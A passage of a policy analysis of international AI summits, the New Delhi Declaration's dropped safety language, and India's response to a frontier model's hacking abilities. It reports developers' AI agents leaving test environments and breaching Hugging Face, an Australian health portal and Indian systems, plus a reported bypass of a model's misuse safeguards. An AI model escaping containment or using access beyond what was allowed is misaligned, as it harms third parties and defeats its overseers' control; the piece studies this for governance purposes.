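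Velasco and colleagues don't answer this objection, and they come close to admitting it when they write that keeping governments committed will matter more than any particular institutional design. They published before Vance's speech in Paris, when the US government's support for the summits was easier to assume. Perhaps the other 14 members of Track 1 could press the two frontier powers harder than a looser forum could, but the proposal includes no means of doing so.

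*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a Geneva security-policy centre, offers more support for the narrow approach. It argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on catastrophic risk. Part of its evidence is Bessent's statement in May that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from terrorists, which is clearly in both governments' interest. However, the rest of its evidence includes laws in Brazil and South Korea and guidance from India, so it also supports the view that agreement is spreading well beyond the frontier powers.

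### Harm outside the group

People in countries without frontier developers may bear much of the harm. The Australian government says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia. American models also reached Indian systems. A channel between the United States and China would not have alerted Australia or India.

The proposal would help these two countries, since both would sit in Track 1. It would do much less for Kenya or Brazil, because Track 2 differs in subject as well as membership. A Kenyan minister could use Track 2 to discuss AI in clinics but would have no regular chance to ask why a company had set its bioweapons threshold where it did. Velasco and colleagues say that the summits should address the needs of the Global South, but they do not say how that would affect Track 1's decisions.

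The core group could easily narrow this gap without sharing secrets or needing a hundred governments to approve a text. It could publish its thresholds in draft, invite comments from every government, and promise to warn any country affected by a model's behaviour.

Including companies is harder to defend. Alanoca and Okolo think the summits went wrong through corporate capture and the exclusion of civil society, and they want the next one, in Geneva in 2027, to correct both. Under the two-track plan, OpenAI could attend the meetings on frontier risk while most African governments could not. Velasco and colleagues reply that the companies have the technical knowledge and would have to carry out whatever the group agreed. As a compromise, they suggest observer status, which would deny companies a formal vote but still let them lobby the voting members.

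### States left outside

Governments excluded from a core group can join other organisations. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai, with 29 founding members. It is open to any country and plans to set standards, according to The Indian Express' *Don’t wait for consensus on AI governance*. A government that had no part in writing Track 1's rules might prefer the organisation's standards. Such a government could also host data centres for a developer that wanted to avoid Track 1's rules.

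*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, does more to address this problem than the two-track paper. It proposes that a core group adopt binding rules on dangerous AI first and then extend them to every country, so that nobody can develop such systems outside the agreement. Velasco and colleagues would let more countries into Track 1 as those countries became more capable, but they don't describe how the rest would adopt Track 1's rules.

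The history of nuclear testing suggests that outsiders can accept a deal made by a few powers. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, then opened it to everyone. India was not one of the negotiators, but it signed that year. It objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the terms were unequal, and a rule that mainly restrained frontier AI developers would look more like the test ban.

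France and China, which were building up new arsenals at the time, also refused to sign the test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The ban therefore failed to cover the next states that mattered. The two-track proposal covers such states fairly well, because its core group includes India and the United Arab Emirates, which don't build frontier models but might later.

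## Did the New Delhi Declaration weaken the norm, and who weakened it?

Governments had already dropped the most important parts of the norm in Paris, a year before the New Delhi Declaration, and the need to please 90 countries explains only some of what the declaration left out. Still, the declaration doesn't mention catastrophic risk, which seems to support those who prefer a small group of frontier powers and expect large summits to produce weak texts.

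The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists 92 endorsers. Two are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so 90 countries endorsed it, not the 92 that Singh and colleagues count. The list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. Nigeria joined the Bletchley Declaration and signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement but is not on the New Delhi list.

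### The four summits compared

The Seoul column covers both the leaders' Declaration and the Ministerial Statement.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons (ministers) | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Unintended problems of control | Models that evade human oversight (ministers) | Absent | Absent |
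| Thresholds | Absent | Governments to help identify them (ministers) | Absent | Absent |
| Testing | Developers responsible for safety testing | Safety institutes to cooperate | Absent | A voluntary library of tools and benchmarks |
| Human rights | Present | Present (leaders) | Present | Absent |
| Binding force | None | None | None | None |
| Access | Help to close "the development gap" | A share of the benefits | A priority | The main subject |

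The norm on catastrophic risk weakened most between the Seoul and Paris summits. Governments arrived in Paris without the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped for, though they praised the two earlier summits' work on safety and took note of the voluntary commitments companies had made there.

In New Delhi, governments dropped even that link. The Declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives", without naming Bletchley, Seoul or the companies' commitments. It also lacks the human-rights language of the earlier texts, as rights-focused critics have complained.

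None of the four texts was legally binding, so the New Delhi Declaration released nobody from a legal duty. But its drafters took unusual care to make clear that it was not binding, using the word "voluntary" ten times in fewer than 1,000 words.

### The "Secure and Trusted AI" paragraph

The passage of the Declaration closest to AI safety is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, governments call secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They add that it remains important to better understand "the potential security aspects".

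Like "safety", the words "risk", "frontier", "catastrophic", "rights" and "harm" do not occur anywhere in the Declaration.

The New Delhi Declaration could still be useful without those words. One test is whether an Indian official could have cited it against OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. "Security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting an AI system from attackers, but at Hugging Face the AI agents were the attackers. "Potential security aspects" is vague enough to cover the break-in, but governments agreed only to keep trying to understand such aspects. By contrast, the official could have quoted the Bletchley Declaration's line about developers' "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

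"Security" can be as strong a word as "safety". Britain's AI Security Institute still tests frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. But the institute has testers and a budget, while the Declaration doesn't define "security" or assign anyone any work. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concludes that the Declaration creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

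### Whether the norm itself weakened

The governments that endorsed the New Delhi text did not withdraw from the earlier ones, and the companies' Seoul commitments formally remain in place. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that several companies had yet to publish the safety frameworks they promised, and that their record on transparency and outside evaluation was uneven. It would be unfair to blame the February 2026 summit for these problems, which began before it.

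The more plausible damage is lost time. The Seoul ministers' work on thresholds had no result at the Paris summit, and the New Delhi summit did not take it up either. When the July break-ins became public, governments had no agreed threshold to judge them by. A government that wants one now has to go back to a 2024 statement that China and Brazil never signed and that the United States signed under a previous president.

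It is much less clear that a summit with a different theme would have produced thresholds. The US delegation had come to oppose global AI governance altogether, and China sent a small delegation that said little.

People who work on catastrophic risk have also started to look elsewhere. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, reports that chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but hardly at all in the leaders' public discussions. DGA Group expected much of the effort on these risks to move to groups such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was to meet in Paris the following week with at least 1,000 participants. That association usefully includes Chinese scientists, but it cannot commit any government to anything.

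Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, thinks the press got the story wrong. In a June podcast interview with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he said that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". This figure doesn't show much, because a session on cheaper GPUs would count towards it. His better argument is that trust is broader than safety, since people in poorer countries need AI that is safe and that they can see is safe. That is a good reason to add subjects to the agenda, but not to remove thresholds.

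### The Trusted AI Commons and the Charter

Ravindran's working group had co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Its members were governments and international organisations, with no companies. He said the three chairs never disagreed about the substance of their work, and that all of them wanted to avoid regulation that would stifle AI adoption.

The group's main product is the Trusted AI Commons, an online library of benchmarks, testing tools and advice on good practice. It is meant to help a health ministry planning to introduce a chatbot, for example, find a test in the right language or a method that works with little data, instead of inventing one. Ravindran said that poorer countries lack both the tools and a clear idea of what safety means in their conditions.

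The Commons could make AI in clinics and schools noticeably safer, but it would do little for the catastrophic-risk norm. Its tests are for people deciding whether to use a system, while thresholds are for companies deciding whether to release a model. A public library is also a poor place for tests of dangerous abilities, because developers could train their models on the questions, and questions about making a pathogen might help someone make one.

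IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* includes a framework document for the Commons, but the library itself had not launched by June, four months after the summit. According to Singh and Ravindran, governments had not committed enough money for it to develop its own tests, so at first it will only collect tests developed by others. Ravindran said it would be hosted in India and announced soon, and that the OECD had agreed to feature its resources. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea when he proposed it.

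His group also wrote a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It lists issues a national AI policy should address, such as computing power, training and regulation, and lets each government decide how to address them. Ravindran said almost none of the 22 would have backed a prescriptive version.

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI addresses the summit's own subject, access. It is a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources, supporting innovation that suits local needs, and strengthening national AI industries. Only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, according to Singh and colleagues, so at least 67 of the Declaration's 92 endorsers did not. The Declaration's endorsers "take note" of the Charter, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without approving or rejecting it. Nothing in the Declaration obliges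 a country with spare GPUs to share them. In June, Ravindran mentioned an "AI diffusion roadmap", which may be the Charter or something that grew out of it, and said it remained to be seen how the summit's initiatives would take shape.

The Charter is some evidence that India did not simply trade safety for development. Such a trade should have made the parts of the Declaration about development strong, but they are nearly as weak as the part about security. Something probably weakened the whole text.

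### What the drafts show

The EU's member states had to approve the Declaration before the European Commission could endorse it, so several working documents passed through the Council of the European Union, where those states meet. The earliest, the Council's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), is dated 15 January and contains no draft. The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, contains a full text marked "revised". The Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), a note dated 13 February, repeats that text.

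The draft of 10 February is almost identical to the final Declaration, and the "Secure and Trusted AI" passage is the same word for word. Edits elsewhere corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and fixed the grammar. The summit began on 16 February, so any negotiation over the substance had finished before the delegations arrived.

The Declaration appeared a day late, probably because India was still collecting signatures. Vaishnaw declined to give any details of it on 20 February, which made it look as though governments were still arguing over the wording, but Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that he already had more than 70 signatures and hoped to pass 80. The Indian government later also attributed the delay to collecting signatures, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

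Somebody seems to have removed "safe" or "safety" from at least two names between 11 December and 10 February. IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), the programme for the working group's official event in Chennai on 11 December, calls the planned library the "AI Safety Commons". By 10 February it was the "Trusted AI Commons", and DGA Group says the name changed during the negotiations. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the Declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI".

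The drafts cannot show who weakened the norm. A "revised" draft implies an earlier one, but no earlier draft seems to be public. Without it, nobody outside the talks can tell whether India's first version mentioned frontier risk, whether any government asked for it to, or which government objected. Even a complete set of drafts could mislead, because if Indian officials expected the United States to reject a word, they could have left it out from the start.

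### India's choice of subject

India chose the theme of "impact", the seven working groups and the order of priorities, so it is clearly responsible for keeping frontier risk off the main agenda. Ravindran defends the choice, saying that opening a summit in the Global South with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" would have been the wrong way to frame it when AI could improve basic health care and schooling.

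He gave no source for the number and probably meant it as a figure of speech. The transcript is also machine-generated and may contain errors. But most of the disagreement depends on a number like this. If the risk were one in a million, as Ravindran's argument assumes, almost any government would be right to put clinics first. If it were one in a hundred, a poor country would have at least as much reason as a rich one to want thresholds, since its people would die too.

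India's agenda explains fairly well why the declaration has no thresholds, but not why it omits certain words. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw opened the summit by saying that countries had to find "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and put "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI". The text his government had already circulated contained neither "risks" nor "safety". "Inclusivity" is missing too, according to DGA Group, although it was a central theme of Modi's address. So is linguistic diversity, which India has promoted for years. Indian officials seem unlikely to have cut subjects they favoured unless someone else disliked them.

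### American opposition

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, led the US delegation. On 20 February he told a summit session that "we totally reject global governance of AI". According to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026), he said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control". The United States still endorsed the Declaration, a year after it had refused the Paris statement.

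The two positions are easy to reconcile. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the Trump administration may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The Declaration's subject also suited the administration. Kratsios defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology", by which he meant largely American technology. He brought a "Tech Corps" to help partner countries use AI and a scheme to include those countries' leading AI companies in American exports. The Declaration, in which 90 governments call for wider adoption of AI, in effect promotes those programmes. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

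The choice of adjectives is some further evidence that the drafters in New Delhi had Washington in mind. According to Mohan and Kakkar in Deccan Herald, the Paris statement called for AI that was "human rights-based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The New Delhi declaration kept only "secure" and "trustworthy" and added "robust". Brookings notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also uses "secure" and "trustworthy", and the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

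This evidence is still circumstantial. DGA Group thinks some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but it names no government. The US government also doesn't always avoid the word "safe", which appears in its 2025 guidance to federal agencies. The EU raised objections too, though to particular initiatives that it thought duplicated the UN's work.

Britain's signature is also hard to explain. The British government had found the Paris text too weak on national security, and the New Delhi text has one vague clause on the subject. Singh and colleagues treat the British and American signatures as a sign that India succeeded in balancing different approaches. A less flattering explanation is that the British government preferred to side with Washington both times.

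American pressure, or India's expectation of it, probably best explains the missing words. It explains less about the thresholds, which had disappeared before the Trump administration had much chance to object.

### Paris and the 90 signatures

The Paris summit took place only three weeks after Trump returned to office, and the French organisers had planned it around investment and public-interest AI well before then. RUSI argues that the summit was meant to continue the work begun at Bletchley but turned to boosterism instead. By February 2026 thresholds had been off the summit agenda for a year, and India would have had to bring them back against American opposition. Leaving them off was easier and less visible than removing them would have been. However, India co-chaired the Paris summit, so it did not simply inherit a French decision.

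The French precedent doesn't explain the rest, because the Paris statement still referred to safety and to rights.

The remaining argument is that 90 governments could not have agreed on anything stronger. Ravindran's experience with the guidance note supports it, since even 22 countries would not accept firm instructions. But in March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. If the whole UN membership could accept "safe" and a commitment to human rights in a text about development, 90 governments could have done so two years later, when the main difference was a new US administration.

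The timing also counts against this explanation. The wording had settled by 10 February, when the list of endorsers in the EU's copy was still blank. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit ended, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so they could only accept or refuse a finished text. Indian officials could presumably guess what most governments would accept, but they had a particular reason to worry about the United States, whose refusal had embarrassed France.

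The large number of signatories explains why the Declaration has no capability thresholds better than it explains the missing language on severe risks. No group of 90 governments has ever endorsed capability thresholds for frontier models, and many of them would have little idea what they were agreeing to. But 27 countries did endorse them at the Seoul ministerial, and India could have offered a similar statement on severe risks to whichever governments wanted it. It already offered optional texts, including the Charter and the guidance note, on diffusion, skills, energy and other subjects. The United States could have declined to sign the statement on severe risks and still endorsed the Declaration.

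The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, may help to separate these explanations. If Switzerland puts "safety" and the Seoul thresholds back into its draft, the American explanation will look stronger if the United States refuses to sign, and India's own choices will look more important if it signs. The evidence won't be conclusive, because American officials have begun to speak more favourably about testing models before release since the break-ins of July.

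## Are countries without frontier models exposed to the risk?

Less than seven weeks after the New Delhi summit closed, Anthropic announced a model that could find software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Sixteen days later, India's finance minister met the heads of the country's banks to discuss the danger. India had no part in building the model and no access to it, so the episode is a good test of whether countries without frontier developers are exposed to frontier risk. They are clearly exposed to cyberattacks, but the episode is weaker evidence about biological weapons and loss of control. The Indian government mostly responded by asking for access to the model rather than limits on it.

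### The April announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company had not designed it as a hacking tool, but it was good enough at analysing code to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, some decades old, across every major operating system and web browser, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). In independent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which would take human professionals about 20 hours.

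Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 named partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. This is close to what a developer should do under the catastrophic-risk norm, since the company tested a model, judged it too dangerous for general release and held it back. But Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside contractor's systems on the day of the announcement. Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

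The first participants were in the United States and the UK, according to The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026). No company, bank or government agency from India or most other countries was on the list.

### The finance minister's meeting and the CERT-In advisory

On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and Vaishnaw met bank leaders and regulators. Sitharaman called the threat "unprecedented". She asked the Indian Banks' Association to organise a joint response and told banks to hire the best security specialists they could find, report suspicious activity immediately and share threat information in real time, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). The Paypers' *India tests banking systems against Mythos AI threat* reported that she also compared the possible danger to warfare. Officials nevertheless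 considered the banks' systems secure for now, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* (2026).

Sitharaman admitted that "not much is known" about Mythos, according to Outlook Business. She was relying on a foreign company's description of its own product and on tests by other people, but she still acted before anyone had used the model against an Indian bank. By contrast, two months earlier Abhishek Singh had cited the absence of disasters as a reason to talk about other things.

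Three days after the meeting, CERT-In issued a "high-severity" advisory covering models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The agency told organisations to assume that attackers could exploit any newly published flaw within hours, and to install critical fixes within a day. *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), a note by the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co, explains that the advisory lacks the legal force of CERT-In's 2022 directions. The firm adds that the agency has previously required organisations to show that they follow such advisories, so companies would be unwise to ignore this one. Law firms have a commercial interest in compliance worries, but the point seems reasonable.

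CERT-In followed up on 25 May with a longer *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), and India's securities regulator set up a task force on AI threats. Singapore, which is also outside the two main frontier powers, responded sooner than India. Its Cyber Security Agency published an *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement.

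### Checking Indian systems without Mythos

India has unusually large public digital systems to protect. Hundreds of millions of people depend on Aadhaar, the national identity system, and on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which handles more than 18 billion transactions a month. Kazim Rizvi, founder of the Indian think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that an attacker with a model like Mythos could combine mediocre flaws across several connected systems, without needing one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar. He called India's exclusion from Glasswing "a security and sovereignty concern".

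Indian companies also maintain software that other countries use. Infosys, for example, makes Finacle, a banking system with customers in several countries. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the industry association Nasscom used this argument when it asked Anthropic to admit Indian firms. It is one of the better arguments for admitting more firms, since a flaw in Finacle would endanger banks outside India too.

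While they waited, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services checked their software with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker Anthropic model. CERT-In tested Aadhaar and government login systems, Outlook Business reported, citing Bloomberg. By July the agency had a "war room" where officials used substitute models to find and fix flaws. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, called this a "dry run" for Mythos. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, puts the substitutes at 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities but doesn't explain where that figure comes from.

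If the estimate is roughly right, Indian defenders were less helpless without Mythos than the public alarm implied, but attackers could also use models of that strength. Anthropic's restriction would then have protected India only against the most capable attacks.

### The wait for access

The Indian government approached both Anthropic and the US administration about using Mythos in a secure environment inside India, and its foreign ministry joined the talks. The organisation that runs UPI also asked for access. Officials said they would not lobby for individual private companies, and they were already considering how to respond when other developers built similar models.

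On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Fewer than ten were Indian, and none of India's large IT firms was included, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). A few days later The Indian Express reported that CERT-In and three other government bodies were understood to have received access.

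That report seems to have been premature in CERT-In's case. Krishnan said on 13 July that the government was still negotiating. In November, The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reported that CERT-In had received the model only "recently", so India's main cybersecurity agency appears to have waited about seven months after the announcement for access.

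Even then, CERT-In limited itself to small experiments with Mythos, because the model runs on servers that the Indian government doesn't control. A full check of a power company's systems would mean sending sensitive data abroad. Access helped India find its own weaknesses, but an American company might then know about them too. The agency's caution looks sensible, because the Financial Times had reported in June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

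### The June cut-off and the "kill switch"

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a commercial model that Anthropic had launched days earlier, with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biotechnology. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for all customers worldwide.

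The dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards worked. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but that officials apparently believed someone had found a way to bypass the safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and thought it revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but said the directive had not followed one. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. The government seems to have published no evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

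The order caused a second round of alarm in India, this time about American control. Neehar Pathare, who runs an Indian cybersecurity company, said in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* that the order created an "immediate and dangerous asymmetry of defence". Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* compared the order with the technology controls that followed India's 1974 nuclear test, and noted that India was the second-largest market for Anthropic's models. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* pointed out that the order did not distinguish between a bank in Mumbai and a hospital in Nairobi.

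It isn't clear how much Indian security work stopped. Indian organisations had been testing Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said the order affected only two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Indian commentary mostly overlooks the difference between Mythos Preview and the affected models.

Krishnan raised the matter in Washington later that month, on the sidelines of a summit on Pax Silica, an American-led project to build AI supply chains without China. On 25 June he said US officials had told him they would not withdraw a technology from India after providing it, which he took as an assurance (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*).

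This guarantee is weak because it rests on Krishnan's account of a conversation and covers only access that India already has. Less than three weeks later, he was still describing American export controls as a hurdle to getting Mythos.

A firm guarantee of access could also conflict with the catastrophic-risk norm. Developers sometimes learn what a model can do only after they release it. If users found that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company would have to withdraw it, in India as elsewhere, and a promise never to cut off access would rule that out. Krishnan also said that the Americans were considering a review of models before release. That would suit India much better, because a problem found before release does not interrupt anybody's work, so India's interest in steady access is a reason to want earlier testing rather than weaker limits.

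### How far India accepted the danger

The Indian government treated a frontier capability as a national danger within weeks, but it may have overreacted. Security researchers told Reuters that people had used AI to look for software flaws for years, and that finding a flaw is only the beginning of an attack. Financial Express' *India, tech firms examine cyber risks linked to Anthropic's next-generation Mythos AI* quotes Isaac Evans, founder of the software-security firm Semgrep, who saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policy makers". On this view, the April meeting is evidence that ministers were following the news, but only weak evidence of how exposed Indian banks were.

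Events later in the year make that view hard to defend, even though they didn't depend on Mythos's most impressive skills. According to Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, CERT-In said in its October advisory on the test intrusions and criminals' use of AI agents that AI had exploited ordinary weaknesses "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers". Even if Evans is right about Mythos, India would still be exposed, because many of its systems were open to much simpler attacks.

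A government can also accept the danger without accepting the norm. The measures of April and May assigned the work to Indian banks, companies and agencies. The government asked Anthropic for access, but it does not seem to have asked Anthropic or its competitors to adopt a threshold or hold back the next model. M. Nagaraju, the civil servant in charge of financial services, called Mythos "a threat and opportunity", and by July Krishnan was stressing the chance to fix flaws that companies had neglected for years. This helps explain why the same government saw no reason to pause in September.

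CERT-In went further in October and told AI developers how to run their tests. It advised them to isolate test environments and enforce the boundary with technical controls rather than instructions to the model. It also advised them to shut an agent down automatically if it reaches someone else's system, and to give an independent person the authority to stop it, according to The Indian Express. These measures are close to the safeguards the norm calls for, and this time the advice applied to the companies that built the models. By then the government knew that developers' tests had harmed Indian organisations.

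### When holding back looks like shutting out

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that for countries in the Global South, security policies built around frontier AI amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment". On this view, regulation that starts at a certain amount of computing power becomes a barrier for local developers, and their countries end up renting AI from the North. The policies also overlook the surveillance and targeted weapons that people in the Global South already face.

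Mythos supports the part about dependence but fits the part about barriers less well, since no safety rule had stopped an Indian company from building an equivalent. Paras Chopra, who runs the Indian AI research lab Lossfunk, described building a model of Fable's class as "a compute and funding game". India already lacked the money and GPUs before there were any restrictions.

The argument also tends to merge two decisions. In April Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model for safety reasons, and in June the US government imposed an export control that Anthropic opposed. Only the reaction to the April decision is much evidence of how India responds when a developer follows the norm, and it was milder than the talk of sovereignty suggests. The ministry, Nasscom and the payments organisation wanted to join the list. No reported request was for Anthropic to abolish the list and release Mythos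 to everyone.

They had a fair complaint, because Glasswing gave some companies access to Mythos and not others. JPMorgan Chase could use it to look for weaknesses in its own systems, but the State Bank of India could not. If Anthropic had kept Mythos to itself, no bank would have had it.

Anthropic could reply that Indians benefited anyway. By May, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many presumably in software that runs on Indian computers, and a fix by Microsoft protects its users in India as well as in the United States. Admitting more members would also have given outsiders more ways to gain access, and some had gained it on the first day.

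This reply covers shared software, but not systems that only India uses, such as Aadhaar. It also assumes that people install fixes quickly. ThePrint cites a finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack on it fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. ThePrint adds that India's public banks and government departments don't work at that speed. Publishing a fix also tells attackers that a flaw exists, so a programme that makes the world's software safer could leave slow updaters in more danger for a while.

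Many Indians concluded that the country needed its own frontier model. An unnamed industry expert who spoke to ThePrint disagreed, because the targets are ordinary banking software and operating systems. The makers of that software need to keep testing and fixing it, and they can do much of that with the models they already have. The expert's view seems right for at least the next few years, given how far behind Indian developers are.

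The more useful remedy is a fairer list. Anthropic moved in that direction in June, but it may have chosen the new members partly by their countries' alliances. An anonymous source told The Indian Express that people in the company believed "allied democracies" needed access to defensive tools. This single remark may not describe the actual rules. If it does, a hospital in a country without close ties to Washington would be shut out however well it met the security requirements, and its government could reasonably doubt that safety was the reason. Published criteria based on how many people depend on a system, and how well the applicant can protect the model, would be easier to defend.

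### Poorer countries

India had advantages that most developing countries lack. It is a large market for Anthropic, its IT companies run systems for foreign clients, and it could raise the matter directly with the US government. Even so, CERT-In seems to have waited seven months. A government with none of those advantages would probably wait longer or receive nothing.

Countries without frontier models may have fewer digital systems to attack, but those they have are likely to be worse defended. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that countries whose governments are less able to audit and monitor AI are more exposed, especially if they adopt systems built elsewhere. Segun and colleagues think the same about Africa, for similar reasons. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that failures and misuse can spread abroad from countries with weak oversight, so well-governed states are exposed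 too. For example, criminals who took over poorly protected servers in one country could use them to attack banks in another. Frontier powers therefore have a selfish reason to help with other countries' defences.

These arguments for greater harm are plausible, but they are based on the weakness of institutions rather than on measured harm. Comparing actual losses across countries would give much better evidence. Bengio and colleagues are more careful, saying that risks may take different forms in different places because AI adoption, infrastructure and institutions differ. Their view allows for some risks being lower in poorer countries.

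Low AI adoption offers some protection, since a clinic that doesn't use a chatbot can't receive bad advice from it. But an attacker can target a victim's computer whether or not the victim uses AI, so the low rates of AI use across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America do little to reduce the risk of cyberattack.

Bengio and colleagues also say it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and that this depends partly on who gets access to models. Defenders in critical sectors have trouble adopting AI tools because there are no standard ways to check their quality, a constraint attackers don't face. CERT-In's small experiments in November are an example, though CERT-In at least had staff who could run them. Access to Mythos might change very little in a country without such an agency.

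### Biological weapons and loss of control

A finance minister would probably find biological risk harder to take up. Indian engineers could run a weaker model on Finacle and see the flaws for themselves, but nobody can safely test an engineered disease that way. The evidence is also less settled. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to tell how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop a novice who had a model's help.

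Poorer countries could be more exposed to a pandemic than to cyberattacks, because infection would reach people who have never used a computer. These countries generally waited longer for vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and there is little reason to expect that to change in the next one.

The complaint about exclusion is weaker for biology. A bank needs to find the weaknesses in its own software, but very few people have a legitimate need for help with dangerous pathogens. Companies can also restrict such help without a list of approved countries. Fable's safeguards were supposed to block dangerous requests from anyone, so an Indian student and an American one would get the same refusal. The complaint would be stronger if a company gave a less restricted model to selected vaccine laboratories, all in rich countries.

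Bengio and colleagues judged in February that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it, though the systems were improving in relevant ways. That may still be true, since people regained control after the test break-ins of July. But their finding that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world, based on evidence published before December 2025, is already out of date.

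Access to frontier models would help least against this risk. The models that reached Indian systems found and used the same exposed password again in separate operations. With Mythos, CERT-In could have found some weaknesses of this kind sooner, but it could not have stopped another company's agent from leaving its test environment. India depended entirely on the developer to do that.

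## What governments did when asked to restrain frontier AI

If a third pole exists, its members should act alike when other governments ask for limits on frontier developers. Between July and November 2026, India and other large developing countries had five chances to take a common position on AI, but they split. Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates joined the first text from that period to place substantial demands on developers, while India, Brazil and Indonesia were not among its original endorsers. None of the six signed the second such text.

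| Occasion | Asked of frontier developers | Offered on access |
|---|---|---|
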